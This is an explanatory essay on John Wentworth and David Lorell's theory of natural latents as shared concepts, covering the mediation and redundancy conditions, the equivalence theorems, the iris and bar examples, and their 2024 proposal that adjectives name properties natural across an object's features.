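# Wentworth and Lorell on the meaning of adjectives: shared concepts as natural latents

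## The question of shared concepts and the idea of a natural latent

On 22 August 2024 John Wentworth and David Lorell, who research the theory behind AI alignment, published *Interoperable High Level Structures* on the web forum LessWrong. They propose that an adjective such as "red" refers to one value of a property that many separate parts of an object each carry. They argue that different people can learn the same property because two mathematical conditions tightly limit how much their versions of it can differ. The post is short, and they warn that it is rough. It relies on their earlier work on how two minds can share a concept at all.

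### Learning a word from three examples

Children need perhaps one to three examples to learn roughly what a word means. Wentworth and Lorell take this as evidence that children first sort the world into categories by watching it, and only later hear a word attached to one of them. So few examples would not be enough if children also had to learn the category from them.

In *Towards a Less Bullshit Model of Semantics*, a post from June 2024, Wentworth and Lorell calculate how much information a child would need to learn a word if any yes-or-no function of the child's visual input could be its meaning. In their example, the input is an image of one million bits, so there are 2^1,000,000 possible images. Each function gives a yes or a no for every image, so there are 2^(2^1,000,000) functions, and singling one out takes 2^1,000,000 bits of information. Hearing "Yes, that's a dog" supplies something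 like one bit. The number 2^1,000,000 has about 300,000 digits, while the number of atoms in the observable universe has around eighty.

The count treats every function as an equally good candidate, which no real learner does. A strong built-in preference for some functions would help a child as much as a short list of candidates would. Either way, something has narrowed the options before the child sees the first example. It is harder to explain why the options are narrowed in much the same way for the child and for the adult who points at the dog.

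The question of shared concepts is hard because two minds can agree on every prediction and still work quite differently inside. In *Natural Latents* (September 2025), Wentworth and Lorell connect this difficulty with the philosopher W. V. O. Quine, who popularised the point that different models can make identical testable predictions. In their toy case from *Why Care About Natural Latents?* (May 2024), Alice explains a string of numbers as rolls of a biased die, while Bob predicts the same numbers equally well with a large, messy neural network in which nothing obvious corresponds to the die's bias.

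The natural abstraction hypothesis says that such differences usually have little effect. LessWrong's page on *Natural Abstraction* divides it into two claims. First, the physical world abstracts well, meaning that the information about a system that matters from far away is much smaller than the system's full state. These small summaries are the objects and concepts that people ordinarily use. Second, a wide variety of minds will learn approximately the same summaries.

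Wentworth and Lorell want a precise version of this mainly for AI interpretability, the study of what goes on inside trained networks. In *Why Care About Natural Latents?* they argue that most of the value of interpretability lies in matching something inside the network to something in the world that people also have a concept of, rather than in the easier job of reducing the network to a simpler equivalent circuit. An AI system that is to follow human values faces the same matching problem, because people care about things like friends and good-looking trees, and did so long before they knew about quantum fields. Checking a match requires some account of what a human concept is, and in *Towards a Less Bullshit Model of Semantics* they complain that interpretability researchers lack one and are guessing blindly. They approach the problem through word meanings because whatever a word can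 point to is, almost by definition, something that two minds share.

### Mediation and redundancy

A latent variable, or latent, is a quantity that a mind uses in its model to explain its observations but does not observe directly, such as the bias of Alice's die. Wentworth and Lorell introduced natural latents in a December 2023 post, also titled *Natural Latents*, while trying to condense their earlier results on abstraction. A natural latent must meet two conditions over some set of observed parts of the world. Here the latent is Λ, and there are just two parts, X₁ and X₂.

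The first condition is mediation. Given the latent, the parts are independent of one another:

P(X₁, X₂ | Λ) = P(X₁ | Λ) · P(X₂ | Λ)

Λ therefore accounts for everything the two parts have in common. When this holds only approximately, the mediation error ε_med is the information the parts still share given Λ, I(X₁; X₂ | Λ), measured in bits.

The second is redundancy. Either part alone is enough to work out the latent, so that Λ = f₁(X₁) = f₂(X₂) for some functions f₁ and f₂. The approximate version puts a ceiling on the uncertainty that remains after seeing one part:

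H(Λ | X₁) ≤ ε_red and H(Λ | X₂) ≤ ε_red

Here H is entropy, a measure of remaining uncertainty on which a fair coin flip counts as one bit.

Wentworth and Lorell illustrate redundancy with a picture of a bicycle, in which any small patch of the frame gives away the colour. They attach no numbers to the bicycle, so the ones that follow are only for illustration. Let the bicycle be red or blue with equal chance, let X₁ and X₂ be the readings of two patches, and suppose that an observer misreads each patch 1% of the time, independently. Before anyone looks, the colour has one bit of entropy. After one patch it has

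−0.01 log₂ 0.01 − 0.99 log₂ 0.99 ≈ 0.08 bits.

The misreadings are independent, so once the colour is known, one reading gives no further information about the other. Colour is therefore a natural latent over the patches, with a mediation error of zero and a redundancy error of 0.08 bits.

Latents that fail are easy to find. A latent that always takes the same value is perfectly redundant, since either patch is enough to determine it, but it leaves about 0.86 bits of agreement between the patches unexplained. A latent that combines the colour with the exact pattern of scratches on the left patch mediates perfectly, but it is not redundant because the right patch gives no information about those scratches.

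Natural latents do not always exist, and exact ones are rare. Wentworth and Lorell show that two parts have an exact natural latent only if some function of the first always equals some function of the second, and the parts are independent given that shared value. The bicycle example, with its 1% of misreadings, has no exact natural latent because every combination of readings can occur, so no informative function of one patch always matches a function of the other. Their physical example is also approximate. Well-separated chunks of a gas at equilibrium give nearly the same temperature when measured, and given the temperature, their detailed states are close to independent.

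### Why two natural latents must agree

The central theorem is that a mediator determines any redundant latent. Suppose Λ mediates between X₁ and X₂, and another latent Λ′ can be worked out from either X₁ or X₂ alone. Then Λ′ can be worked out from Λ. The adjectives proposal draws on the version of this theorem in *(Approximately) Deterministic Natural Latents*, a July 2024 post. There, Wentworth and Lorell picture the mediator as a pipe between X₁ and X₂. Information about Λ′ is at both ends, and the pipe is the only connection, so that information must have gone through it.

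With errors, the result is

H(Λ′ | Λ) ≤ ε_med + 2ε_red

They prove this with diagrams, but it also follows from ordinary information theory. The uncertainty about Λ′ given Λ is the uncertainty that would remain if one also saw X₁, plus the information X₁ would add about Λ′. The first term is at most ε_red, because X₁ alone nearly determines Λ′. X₂ also nearly determines Λ′, so, given Λ, X₁ can add only slightly more information about Λ′ than it adds about X₂. The second term is therefore at most ε_med, which bounds what X₁ adds about X₂, plus another ε_red for the uncertainty about Λ′ that remains given X₂.

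In the paper's example, Carol flips a coin of unknown bias 1,000 times, notes whether heads or tails came up more often, and then flips it another 1,000 times. Knowing the second batch leaves 0.058 bits of uncertainty about which side came up more often in the first. The theorem implies that knowing the coin's bias would leave at most about 0.12 bits.

If both latents are natural, each is a mediator and each is redundant, so the theorem applies in both directions, and either latent can be worked out from the other up to a small error. Two natural latents over the same parts are equivalent in this sense, though they need not look alike. Suppose Alice thinks in terms of the bicycle's colour, while Bob has no notion of that colour and just remembers how the left patch looked. Bob's latent mediates exactly, and it can be recovered perfectly from the left patch and to within 0.14 bits from the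 right one. The theorem guarantees that at most 0.16 bits of uncertainty about Alice's latent remain once Bob's is known, and at most 0.14 bits about Bob's once Alice's is known. The actual figure is 0.08 bits in both directions. A word that Alice attaches to "red" would therefore refer to nearly the same thing for Bob.

The 2025 paper also gives a converse, which makes the choice of conditions look much less arbitrary. Suppose Alice has a mediating latent and wants a guarantee that it can be translated into Bob's terms whatever mediating latent he uses. Bob could use X₁ itself, which trivially mediates between X₁ and X₂, or he could use X₂. Alice's latent must therefore be a function of X₁ alone and also a function of X₂ alone. This is the redundancy condition, so only natural latents have the guarantee.

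The theorem doesn't show that a mind will look for natural latents, but Wentworth and Lorell offer an intuition for why it might. A natural latent is the smallest mediator, so a system that has to pass its predictions through a narrow channel should tend to find it. It is also the largest redundant latent, so a system that has to avoid depending on any single input should tend to track it. This argument is plausible but much weaker than a proof, and the second half of the natural abstraction hypothesis needs some argument of this kind.

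### A looser definition and a failed proof

The definition of redundancy above is the strict, "deterministic" one, in which each part must nearly determine the latent. The original definition was looser and allowed "stochastic" natural latents, which may keep some randomness that neither part reveals, as long as the second part adds almost nothing about the latent once you have seen the first. One reader gives the example of a bathroom mirror that fogs over and skin that gets goose pimples at the same temperatures. You can learn nearly as much about the temperature from either sign as from both, but you still don't know the temperature.

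On 22 August 2025, in *(∃ Stochastic Natural Latent) Implies (∃ Deterministic Natural Latent)*, Wentworth and Lorell announced a proof that wherever the looser kind exists, the strict kind exists too, with comparable error. The proof was wrong because it relied on a false lemma about resampling, which means replacing a latent with a fresh random draw based on one of the parts. That October, Lorell (2025) reported in *Resampling Conserves Redundancy & Mediation (Approximately) Under the Jensen-Shannon Divergence* that Jeremy Gillen and Alfred Harwood had disproved the lemma. He proved a version of the lemma that measures error differently, but the main claim stayed open until August 2026, when a new proof appeared in Lean, a language in which a computer checks every step. The claim is therefore true, but the proven bound on the error is loose. The first version of the new proof allowed the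 strict latent's total error to be up to 1,771 times the looser one's, and later work has reduced that factor to 96.

The proposal about adjectives never depended on this. It uses deterministic latents from the start, and so does the theorem in the 2025 paper.

### What the two minds must already share

The equivalence depends on three assumptions. Both minds must explain everything that X₁ and X₂ have in common, which is the mediation condition again. They must make the same predictions about X₁ and X₂, though they may disagree about the rest of the world and may have learned from different sources. They must also divide what they observe into the same parts.

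This last requirement matters because the mathematics depends on which patches a mind uses, though not on how it encodes each one. If Bob split the picture of the bicycle into hue and brightness instead of left and right, he might learn almost nothing from the brightness about red versus blue, and colour would no longer be a natural latent over his parts. Wentworth answers in *Towards a Less Bullshit Model of Semantics* that he is usually willing to assume that minds converge on which things are close together in space and time, and so can cut the world into the same local pieces. That seems fair for creatures that move around in the same physical space, but it assumes a shared concept, which is the sort of thing the theory set out to explain.

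Agreement on predictions raises more technical problems, since no two minds agree exactly. In *Natural Latents Are Not Robust To Tiny Mixtures* (June 2024), Wentworth and Lorell showed that near agreement is not enough, at least when it is measured by Kullback–Leibler divergence, as in their proofs. This divergence is roughly the number of bits of evidence needed to move someone from one set of predictions to the other.

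Their counterexample is a communication channel with an input X₁ of a million bits and an output X₂ of the same size. Alice is almost certain that the output copies the input, and assigns a probability of about 2^−50 to the output being unrelated noise. Bob assigns these probabilities the other way round. The divergence between their distributions is only about 50 bits, which is small compared with a million. For Alice, the million-bit input is a natural latent, with an error of about a billionth of a bit. For Bob, the empty latent, which carries no information, is natural to about the same precision.

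How serious this is depends on what should count as a small disagreement. Alice and Bob would each offer odds of around a quadrillion to one against the other's picture of the channel, and in everyday terms they flatly contradict one another. A commenter under the post doubted that the behaviour was a fault, since a short paper with one decisive experiment can rightly change how neuroscientists divide up the brain. Wentworth and Lorell partly grant this in the post, writing that a small divergence doesn't imply that two distributions are all that close. They are reluctant to give up the measure because they hope to connect the theory to thermodynamics later. The commenter is probably right about the example, but the example still rules out any general bound of the kind Wentworth and Lorell wanted, and only a bound that holds under approximate agreement would apply to real minds.

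They found a partial fix, in which each agent builds its latent by resampling. The two latents still differ in content by about a million bits, but their implications about the channel differ by only about 100 bits on average. In July 2024 they extended this result to any pair of distributions, but the bound worsens as the number of parts grows, and they call it mediocre.

By August they preferred a different solution, which was to switch to minimum description length. This approach scores a model by how many bits it takes to write down the model and the data together. In a footnote to *Interoperable High Level Structures*, they call divergence between the minds' models the main loophole in the uniqueness of natural latents and say that this switch is the best way to close it. They still use probabilities in the rest of the post because the mixtures they need for adjectives are easier to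 picture that way, so the loophole stays open in the version of the argument that they apply to "red".

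## Two accounts of nouns, June and July 2024

The equivalence theorem holds for any set of parts, so it doesn't determine which parts of the world a mind should compare, or which of the resulting latents get words. Wentworth and Lorell tried two answers for nouns. In June 2024 they looked for latents over the features of a single object, and in July over many objects of the same kind. By August they had concluded, in *Interoperable High Level Structures*, that the two accounts are not equivalent and can't both be correct and complete.

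### Nouns as cluster labels

In *Towards a Less Bullshit Model of Semantics*, Wentworth and Lorell describe understanding as a kind of updating. When Alice hears that a fox jumped, something in her brain turns the words into values of variables in her model of the world, and she updates on those values. Wentworth and Lorell ask which variables a single word could refer to. The candidates must be rich enough to cover most everyday words, but few enough that a child can match a word to one of them after a handful of examples. Each must also have an equivalent in other people's models, or Bob would update on something different from Alice when he heard the same sentence.

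Their first candidate is a cluster label. If each object is a point in a space whose axes are its features, similar objects form clusters, and a noun names one of the clusters. Alice and Bob each run a clustering algorithm on the objects they have seen, which assigns a label to every object. The label mediates if the features are independent within each cluster. It is redundant if Alice can still estimate it confidently while ignoring any one feature. If both conditions hold, and Alice and Bob also make the same predictions about new objects, their labels are nearly interchangeable. A child then needs only about one example per cluster to learn the words.

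This redundancy condition is weaker than the one in the 2025 paper by Wentworth and Lorell, which requires each part alone to determine the latent. With two parts, the conditions are nearly the same, because dropping one part leaves only the other. With more parts, they can differ. Suppose, with made-up numbers, that objects come in two equally common kinds, and that each of 100 yes-or-no features matches the kind 70% of the time, independently of the others. Any 99 features leave almost no doubt about the kind, so the label passes the June test. A single feature leaves 0.88 bits of the original one bit of uncertainty, so the label fails the later test. Many ordinary categories probably also have many weak clues and no decisive one. Wentworth and Lorell have nonetheless mostly moved to the stricter condition, which gives much tighter bounds.

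### The iris test

Lorell tried the June account on a classic small dataset of about 150 iris flowers, with four measurements each: the length and width of the sepals and of the petals. He fitted a mixture of Gaussians, a model in which each cluster is a bell-shaped cloud of points, and then fitted it again from a different starting point. The two runs stand in for Alice and Bob. The measurements are independent within each cloud by construction, so the mediation error is zero. The other figures, in bits, were:

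| | First run | Second run |
|---|---|---|
| Information about the label lost without sepal length | 0.021 | 0.034 |
| Lost without sepal width | 0.011 | 0.004 |
| Lost without petal length | 0.048 | 0.031 |
| Lost without petal width | 0.089 | 0.177 |
| Sum of the four losses, before rounding | 0.168 | 0.246 |
| Uncertainty about the label with all four measurements | 0.099 | 0.099 |
| Bound on the uncertainty about this run's label, given the other's | 0.366 | 0.444 |
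| Measured uncertainty | 0.222 | 0.222 |

Each bound adds the run's four losses to the label uncertainty of both runs, so the first bound is 0.168 + 0.099 + 0.099 = 0.366 bits. The labels have an entropy of about 1.57 bits, close to the 1.58 bits of three equally common clusters. The disagreement of 0.222 bits is small by comparison, roughly what would result if the two runs put 3% of the flowers in different clusters.

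The bounds are also looser than they need to be. A short calculation, which Wentworth and Lorell don't give, shows that each bound needn't include the other run's label uncertainty when the label in each run is computed separately, using the same measurements. Leaving it out lowers the bounds to 0.267 and 0.345 bits, and the measured figure is still below both.

But all of these bounds assume that the two runs make identical predictions about new flowers, which they don't. Wentworth and Lorell acknowledge this in *Towards a Less Bullshit Model of Semantics*, and say they left the difference out because they didn't know how to account for it. The result is encouraging, but it doesn't confirm that the theorem works for minds that differ. It was also an easy test, because both runs used the same algorithm, flowers and four measurements, while two people would differ in all of these. The mediation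 error of zero also reflects the choice of model, whereas in real irises of a single species, longer petals tend to be wider.

Wentworth and Lorell ask themselves whether cluster labels are rich enough for everyday language, and answer "Lol no."

### A teacup and the missing features

Their next sketch starts from something two minds are more likely to share, namely which things are close together in space and time. They imagine simulating a teacup as many particles, each with a position and an orientation at every moment. If the cup is rigid, its shape and trajectory describe it with much less information. The shape is where each particle sits relative to a chosen reference particle, and the trajectory is how that reference particle moves and turns over time.

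The shape should be a natural latent over time. Anyone can work it out from the particles at a single moment, which gives redundancy. If the cup moves around randomly for long enough, its shape is also the only part of its early state that still matters to its much later state, which gives mediation.

The cup's trajectory should be a natural latent over its particles. You can work out how the whole cup moved from the path of any one particle, and once you know how the cup moved, learning one particle's path gives you no further information about another's. Wentworth and Lorell point out that this assumes you already know the cup's shape. Otherwise you couldn't work out the reference particle's position from that of the particle you are watching.

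The account so far covers only one teacup, but the word "teacup" refers to a category. Wentworth and Lorell therefore have Alice cluster the shapes of many objects, and they guess that nouns for rigid objects refer to clusters of shapes. In their account, verbs refer to clusters of trajectories, and "free fall" is an example.

Clustering shapes requires features, but the account doesn't specify what the features of a shape are. They could be the height of the cup and the size of its handle, the curvature at various points, or something nobody has a name for. Wentworth and Lorell say this is probably the biggest gap in the model. The gap didn't show up in the iris test because somebody had already chosen the four measurements. Two minds that chose different features might find different clusters, and the theorem would give no reason to expect their labels to match. A more mundane problem is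 that this definition of shape lumps all the objects in a scene into a single variable, when Alice needs one shape for each object.

### An objection from linguistics

The June post opens by dismissing academic semantics in the same language as its title, and a commenter familiar with linguistics objected. The commenter wrote that work on semantics is vast and varied, and that dismissing it without saying which part you mean puts off the people best placed to help. The project is also much narrower than "semantics". People have more concepts than they can communicate, and can communicate more concepts than have a settled word. The commenter thought the post did not distinguish these three groups.

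Wentworth replied that the tone was a deliberate trade-off. Lorell had suggested softening it, but Wentworth expected useful work to come mainly from people who had already found academic semantics unsatisfying, and wanted to attract them. He complained that within the field, the tradition of the logician Richard Montague studies how truth values interact with syntax and leaves out the real world. The commenter answered that linguistics also includes computational work, some of it Bayesian and similar to his own. Wentworth had a similar complaint about the computational approaches he had seen, which extracted meanings from text and so defined words only by their relations to other words.

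The commenter seems to be right about scope, and a footnote in *Towards a Less Bullshit Model of Semantics* makes nearly the same point. According to the footnote, linguists mostly study how the meanings of sentences are built from the meanings of words, while the post is about what the words themselves could mean. That makes the two kinds of work complementary, which is hard to reconcile with calling one of them bullshit. The distinction between kinds of concept also matters for the theory, because natural latents could at best pick out the concepts that people are able to communicate. A further explanation would be needed for why a language has words for only some of them.

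### Nouns as descriptions of a category

*A Solomonoff Inductor Walks Into a Bar*, from 26 July 2024, starts with a customer in a foreign bar who points at an unfamiliar drink and asks for one of those. The bartender points to a picture on the menu to check, the customer says yes, and the expected drink arrives. This could easily have gone wrong. If the customer sorted drinks by colour and the bartender by alcohol content, the customer might ask for a blue drink and get a pink one.

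Both characters are Solomonoff inductors, idealised learners that favour the shortest programs that reproduce their observations. No real mind can be one, since no algorithm finds the shortest program in every case, but the idealisation lets Wentworth and Lorell replace probabilities with description lengths. The description length of a string x, written K(x), is the length in bits of the shortest program that outputs x. K(y | x) is the length of the shortest program that outputs y given x.

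Each drink is a string xᵢ that records everything about one particular glass. A mind describes it with a shared part Λ and a private part φᵢ, from which a fixed machine can reconstruct xᵢ. The two conditions on Λ then become:

- Mediation: Λ and all the private parts together are within ε bits of the shortest such description of the whole set of drinks.
- Redundancy: for each drink separately, Λ and a private part are within ε′ bits of the shortest description of that drink alone.

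As a made-up example, suppose each of four drinks takes 1,000 bits to describe, with 300 for a common recipe and 700 for details of the particular glass. The shortest joint description has 300 + 4 × 700 = 3,100 bits. If Λ is the recipe, both conditions hold exactly. If Λ leaves out 100 bits of the recipe, each drink's separate description must repeat them, and the joint description grows to 200 + 4 × 800 = 3,400 bits, which violates mediation. If Λ contains the full recipe plus 50 bits about the first glass, the joint description stays at 3,100 bits, but using Λ to describe the second glass alone takes 1,050 bits instead of 1,000, which violates redundancy.

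The theorem has the same form as before. If Λ satisfies mediation and Λ′ satisfies redundancy, then

K(Λ′ | Λ) ≤ O(ε + ε′ + log K(x)),

where x is the whole set of drinks and O(…) allows for a constant factor. In other words, a short program can compute Λ′ from Λ. If the customer and the bartender each find a string that satisfies both conditions, either string can be computed from the other in this way. The redundancy condition also means that a short program could work out the recipe from any single drink, so the July account already has the stricter form of redundancy that the June one lacks.

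The customer and the bartender must still agree on which drinks belong together. In the post's example of eight drinks, numbers 1, 2, 5 and 7 share one natural latent, 3 and 4 share another, and 6 and 8 share a third. Drinks in different groups are independent, which here means that describing them together saves no bits over describing them separately.

If a sorting like this exists, it is the only one. Drinks with something in common must be in the same group, because the groups are independent, and drinks with nothing in common must be in different groups, because each group needs a shared latent that isn't empty. Both minds therefore find the same three groups, and by the theorem they find equivalent descriptions of each. When the customer points at drink 7, the bartender takes the description of its group, adds fresh random detail and serves the result, which also fits the customer's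 description.

Real drinks are unlikely to sort so neatly. A mai tai and a daiquiri both contain rum and lime, so they aren't independent and would have to go in the same group. But two mai tais have more in common than a mai tai and a daiquiri do, so no single latent could be natural over that group. *A Solomonoff Inductor Walks Into a Bar* answers that minds sort drinks against background knowledge they already share, and whatever that background covers no longer counts as something the drinks have in common. Wentworth and Lorell guess that natural latents organise this background as well. That may be right, but it moves much of the difficulty to earlier concepts, and someone would have to explain why minds converge on those.

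Description lengths also avoid the problem of minds whose predictions differ slightly, since there are no probabilities to compare. But the customer and the bartender must have observed exactly the same drinks and already divided the world into the same individual drinks, which the post calls its "most egregious simplification". After the 2025 paper, Wentworth and Lorell still lacked a version of the probabilistic theorem that tolerates small differences in prediction, and they said the Solomonoff version gets around this only "to some extent".

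One reviewer of *A Solomonoff Inductor Walks Into a Bar* liked the mathematics but noted the lack of a rigorous example in which such a latent exists. The reviewer suggested constructing one by feeding random strings to a fixed program and treating the outputs as the data, much as a recipe and random details make up the drinks. The reviewer also doubted that compression alone determines people's categories, because people care more about some features than others. A customer who is driving home, for example, has good reason to sort drinks by alcohol content.

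### How the two accounts differ

The June latent is a label for one object, while the July latent describes a whole category. In the iris data, each flower has its own label, which is natural over that flower's four measurements. A July latent would be something like the typical measurements of a cluster and how much they vary, and it would have to be natural over the flowers in the cluster. A footnote in *A Solomonoff Inductor Walks Into a Bar* draws the same contrast between the July method, which searches across data points, and the June method, which searches across the features of each one.

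Either kind of latent can exist without the other. Measuring a single iris gives only four numbers, too few to determine the averages and spreads of its cluster. The cluster's description therefore fails the July redundancy condition, even though the flower's label passes the June one.

Cars, by contrast, could fit the July account but not the June one. Suppose cars come in many colours and each car is one colour all over. They could still share a description in the July sense, with colour among the details of the individual car. But knowing that something is a car doesn't make its panels independent, because one can still infer the colour of the doors from the bonnet. The label "car" therefore fails to mediate between the panels. One could avoid this by counting only one panel among the features, but the June account doesn't specify whether to do that.

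The July latent seems closer to what people mean by a noun. Wentworth and Lorell had already described something similar for dogs, treating a summary of their general properties as a natural latent between individual dogs. The colour that the label "car" doesn't explain is also a natural latent, over the panels, and in August they proposed that adjectives correspond to latents of this kind.

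## The proposal for adjectives, August 2024

In *Interoperable High Level Structures*, Wentworth and Lorell keep both kinds of latent but use them for different kinds of word. For nouns, they use latents that are natural across many objects, as in the July account. The latent for mai tais would consist of their general properties, such as their chemical composition, within the normal range of variation. Nobody knows all these properties, but close study of one or a few mai tais could in principle reveal them.

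Wentworth and Lorell propose that adjectives describe an object's properties, which they define as latents that are natural across the features of a single object. For example, any small part of a car's body shows the car's colour, and a laboratory could sequence a tree's genome from any small part of the tree. Linguists start from a similar idea. Kennedy, in *Adjectives*, describes adjectives as words that introduce properties, which combine with a noun, typically to pick out a subset of the things the noun applies to. But the proposal doesn't explain which properties get adjectives. A tree's genome fits the definition as well as a car's colour does, but no everyday adjective describes it.

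The colour of an apple and the colour of a car are separate variables in a mind's models of those objects, over different features. Even two apples have separate colour variables. The equivalence theorem helps Alice and Bob agree about each variable, but it doesn't explain why either of them would treat the apple's redness and the car's as the same property, which is a harder problem. Wentworth posed this problem using a marker and a car in a companion post from the same day, *A Robust Natural Latent Over A Mixed Distribution Is Natural*. Wentworth and Lorell offer two constructions that might solve it.

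### Mixing the objects

One construction uses a mixture, a made-up object that takes all its features from object 1 with probability α₁, all from object 2 with probability α₂, and so on. A mixture of an apple and a car has either all apple patches or all car patches. This only makes sense if the features are comparable across objects, so that "the left patch" means something for both. A commenter under the companion post suggested thinking of the features as pixels in a field of view, which can show an apple or a car equally well.

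Wentworth and Lorell claim that if a latent over the mixture stays natural as the proportions change, it is also natural over each object separately. If that latent is colour, the apple's colour and the car's colour take values from the same set, and "red" refers to one of those values.

A made-up example, which isn't in either post, shows why the proportions have to change. Let object 1 be a plain tile, whose left and right halves always match, and object 2 a two-tone tile, whose halves always differ. Each half is black or white with equal chance. If a proportion α of the mixture is plain tiles, the two halves share

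I(X₁; X₂) = 1 + α log₂ α + (1 − α) log₂(1 − α) bits.

In a 50/50 mixture of the tiles, the left and right halves share no information, because a black left half leaves the right half equally likely to be black or white. The empty latent, which carries no information, is therefore natural over the mixture. But it isn't natural over either tile, since the halves of each tile share one bit. In a 90/10 mixture, the halves share 0.53 bits, so the empty latent isn't natural over that mixture.

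No other latent does better with these tiles. When the proportions are equal, the two halves have nothing in common, so no informative latent can be redundant. There may be no latent that is natural at every proportion, as is also true for the mixtures of copying and noise in *Natural Latents Are Not Robust To Tiny Mixtures*.

The August post doesn't prove the claim, but the companion post gives two versions of a proof. The easy version requires the latent to be natural at every possible proportion, including 100% object 1. At that proportion the mixture is object 1, so the conclusion is immediate. Wentworth calls this version trivial and says it relies on an overly strong notion of robustness.

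The more ambitious version uses only one mixture. The latent's error must be small for that mixture, and slight changes in the proportions must leave the error unchanged to first order. Under these conditions, the theorem guarantees that if the mixture's error is ε, the error for an object with share αⱼ is at most ε/αⱼ.

This is right for redundancy, and it doesn't require flatness. The redundancy error of a mixture is at least the weighted average of its components' errors, so if each patch alone reveals a latent in the mixture, each patch alone must also reveal it in every object.

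The theorem is false for mediation, and the tiles are a counterexample. At half and half, the empty latent's error is flat because it is at its minimum, zero. The theorem implies that the error for each tile is also zero, but it is actually one bit. Near the end of the proof, one index is used for two different objects, so an average over one object's patches mistakenly becomes an average over the other's.

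A condition between the two versions works, at least for exact latents. With two objects, mediation is an equation between quantities that are at most quadratic in α. A quadratic that is zero at three different points is zero everywhere, so a latent that is exactly natural at three proportions is natural at every proportion, including 100% of either object. With approximate latents, the guarantee could become very weak if the three proportions were close together. Still, the claim in the August post is sound if "as the proportions change" means a real range of proportions.

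### Colour and material

Even where the theorem holds, it may not give a "red" common to apples and cars. Suppose that apples and cars are each red or green with equal chance, and that every patch shows exactly which colour it is and whether the surface is fruit skin or painted metal. In a mixture of apples and cars, once you know the colour, the patches still share information about the material, which amounts to 1 bit if the mixture is 50/50 and 0.47 bits if it is 90/10. (Wentworth and Lorell don't do this calculation.) So colour alone doesn't mediate between the patches. The natural latent is colour plus material, with four values: red skin, green skin, red metal and green metal.

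This latent is natural over apples alone, where the material never varies, and over cars alone, so the theorem's conclusion is true. But it never takes the same value for an apple and a car. The equivalence theorem fixes a latent only up to relabelling, so nothing in the latent puts red skin closer to red metal than to green metal, and someone who grouped red apples with green cars would pass the same test.

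In this example, the latent has to keep the material in order to mediate at 50/50. The commenter under the companion post expected the opposite, reasoning that a latent that has to work at any proportion can't keep traces of apples or cars in particular, so changing the proportions "washes out" everything but redness.

The problem goes away if the features don't reveal the material, and small patches might reveal little about it. If you could guess the kind of object from one patch only 60% of the time, two patches would share about 0.001 bits of information given the colour, so colour would be very nearly natural over that pair. But if the patches' clues were independent, you could guess the kind of object from a hundred of them about 98% of the time, and colour would no longer explain everything they had in common.

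Choosing features that show hue and little else would work better. Red readings from an apple and a car would then be identical, so any latent inferred from a single reading would have to be the same for both. However, this choice builds most of the sameness into the features from the start. The mixture usefully extends that sameness from patches to whole objects, but it doesn't explain why two minds would both have features that isolate hue.

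The same thing happens within a single object. The patches of a car share its colour, gloss and temperature, and a natural latent over the full state of the patches has to include all three. Adjectives seem to describe these components separately. Wentworth writes in *The Plan* (2025), his yearly update on their research, that natural latent conditions can sometimes split a summary into components, such as the separate wires and transistors in the description of a circuit. The method looks for components that are natural over different physical chunks. Colour and gloss belong to the same chunks of a car, so it is hard to see how the method would separate them.

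### One latent for all red things

In the other construction, which doesn't use mixtures, Wentworth and Lorell would look across many objects for a set of features that all share one natural latent. They hope that the features from which one can recover redness will form such a set, and that their shared latent will encode redness. Calling an apple and a car red then means that this latent is natural over several features of each.

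They say little more about it, so what the latent contains is open to interpretation. It has to be something that all red patches have in common and that you can learn from any one of them. The obvious candidate is a description of how red surfaces look, to within their normal variation. It can't be the colour of a particular object, because if the apple's colour and the car's are independent, seeing a patch of the car leaves you as unsure about the apple's colour as before, and redundancy fails.

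On this reading, the construction closely resembles the July account of nouns, with red patches in place of mai tais. In the probabilistic framework, though, a mind that already knew how red surfaces look would have no uncertainty left for the latent to capture. The latent would then be constant, and a constant is trivially natural over anything. It could carry information only while the mind was still learning about red. Using description lengths instead of probabilities would avoid this problem, since a shared description saves bits whether or not anyone is uncertain about it.

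The commenter under the companion post arrived at much the same idea while trying to make sense of the mixture theorem. In the commenter's example, all the cars and all the apples in a set of observations happen to be red. The latent they share is then the concept of redness, which a mind could apply to red ink without working it out again. The commenter's "vague sense of some disconnect" from the theorem was probably justified, because the theorem concerns a latent over the features of one object at a time, while the example involves a latent across many observations.

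The commenter also noticed that the procedure works in reverse. A mind could start by grouping red things and green things, then look for subsets of those groups that share something else, and end up with "car". Being a car then looks like a property, and "greenery" looks like a noun. The commenter doubted that there is a sharp divide between nouns and adjectives. This is a problem for the August proposal if it is meant to explain why languages have nouns and adjectives, but it matters less if the aim is only to find structures that minds share.

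The constructions also differ in what "red" is. In the mixture, red and green are both values of colour, which explains why a surface can't be red all over and green all over at once. A latent for red things is a separate category, and something else would have to connect it with the category of green things.

### Noun first or adjective first

Wentworth and Lorell say they are "pretty uncertain" about which latents should be natural given which others. Perhaps a mind first recognises something as an apple and then looks for a latent, such as redness, that is natural over bits of its skin given that it is an apple. Or perhaps it first accounts for each apple's redness and then finds the category of apples from what they still have in common. They note that both could be true.

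Each order solves a problem that the other leaves unsolved. The label "car" doesn't make a car's panels independent, because they share a colour, but it might once the colour is known. In the mixture of apples and cars, colour doesn't make the patches independent, because they share a material, but it does once the kind of object is known. A mind might refine its nouns and adjectives in turn, using the current version of each to improve the other. Wentworth and Lorell haven't shown that this process would converge, or that two minds would reach the same answer.

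Conditioning on the noun first also brings back the original difficulty. A latent could have the value 1 for red apples and green cars, and 0 for green apples and red cars. Given the kind of object, you can work out this latent from any patch, and it makes the patches independent, so it is just as natural as colour. Conditioning on the noun allows colour to be a natural latent, but it doesn't determine which colour of car matches which colour of apple. That match can be determined only if the features themselves are comparable.

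Linguistics has evidence on how people interpret a noun and an adjective together. In *Compositionality and coercion in semantics*, Partee (2007) describes a principle from her earlier work with Hans Kamp, that listeners interpret the noun in context first and then adjust the adjective to fit. A large mouse, for instance, is large for a mouse. The principle has exceptions. Nobody takes a stone lion to be a live animal, so here the adjective changes how people understand the noun. Partee explains this by a stronger principle, that listeners avoid readings on which a phrase could not apply to anything.

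This is only weak evidence for putting the noun first, because Partee is describing how adults combine words they already know. A child still forming the categories could work in a different order.

### "Tall" and "fake"

Red is an easy case. Partee calls the simplest adjectives intersective. A carnivorous mammal, for example, is something that is both carnivorous and a mammal. She includes colour words such as "purple" and "green" in this class, which suits the proposal best because one property can apply to many kinds of object without changing. The meaning of other adjectives depends on the noun. If Francis is a skilful surgeon who also plays the violin, it doesn't follow that he is a skilful violinist. Surgical skill might be a latent over his operations, but musical skill would be a different latent.

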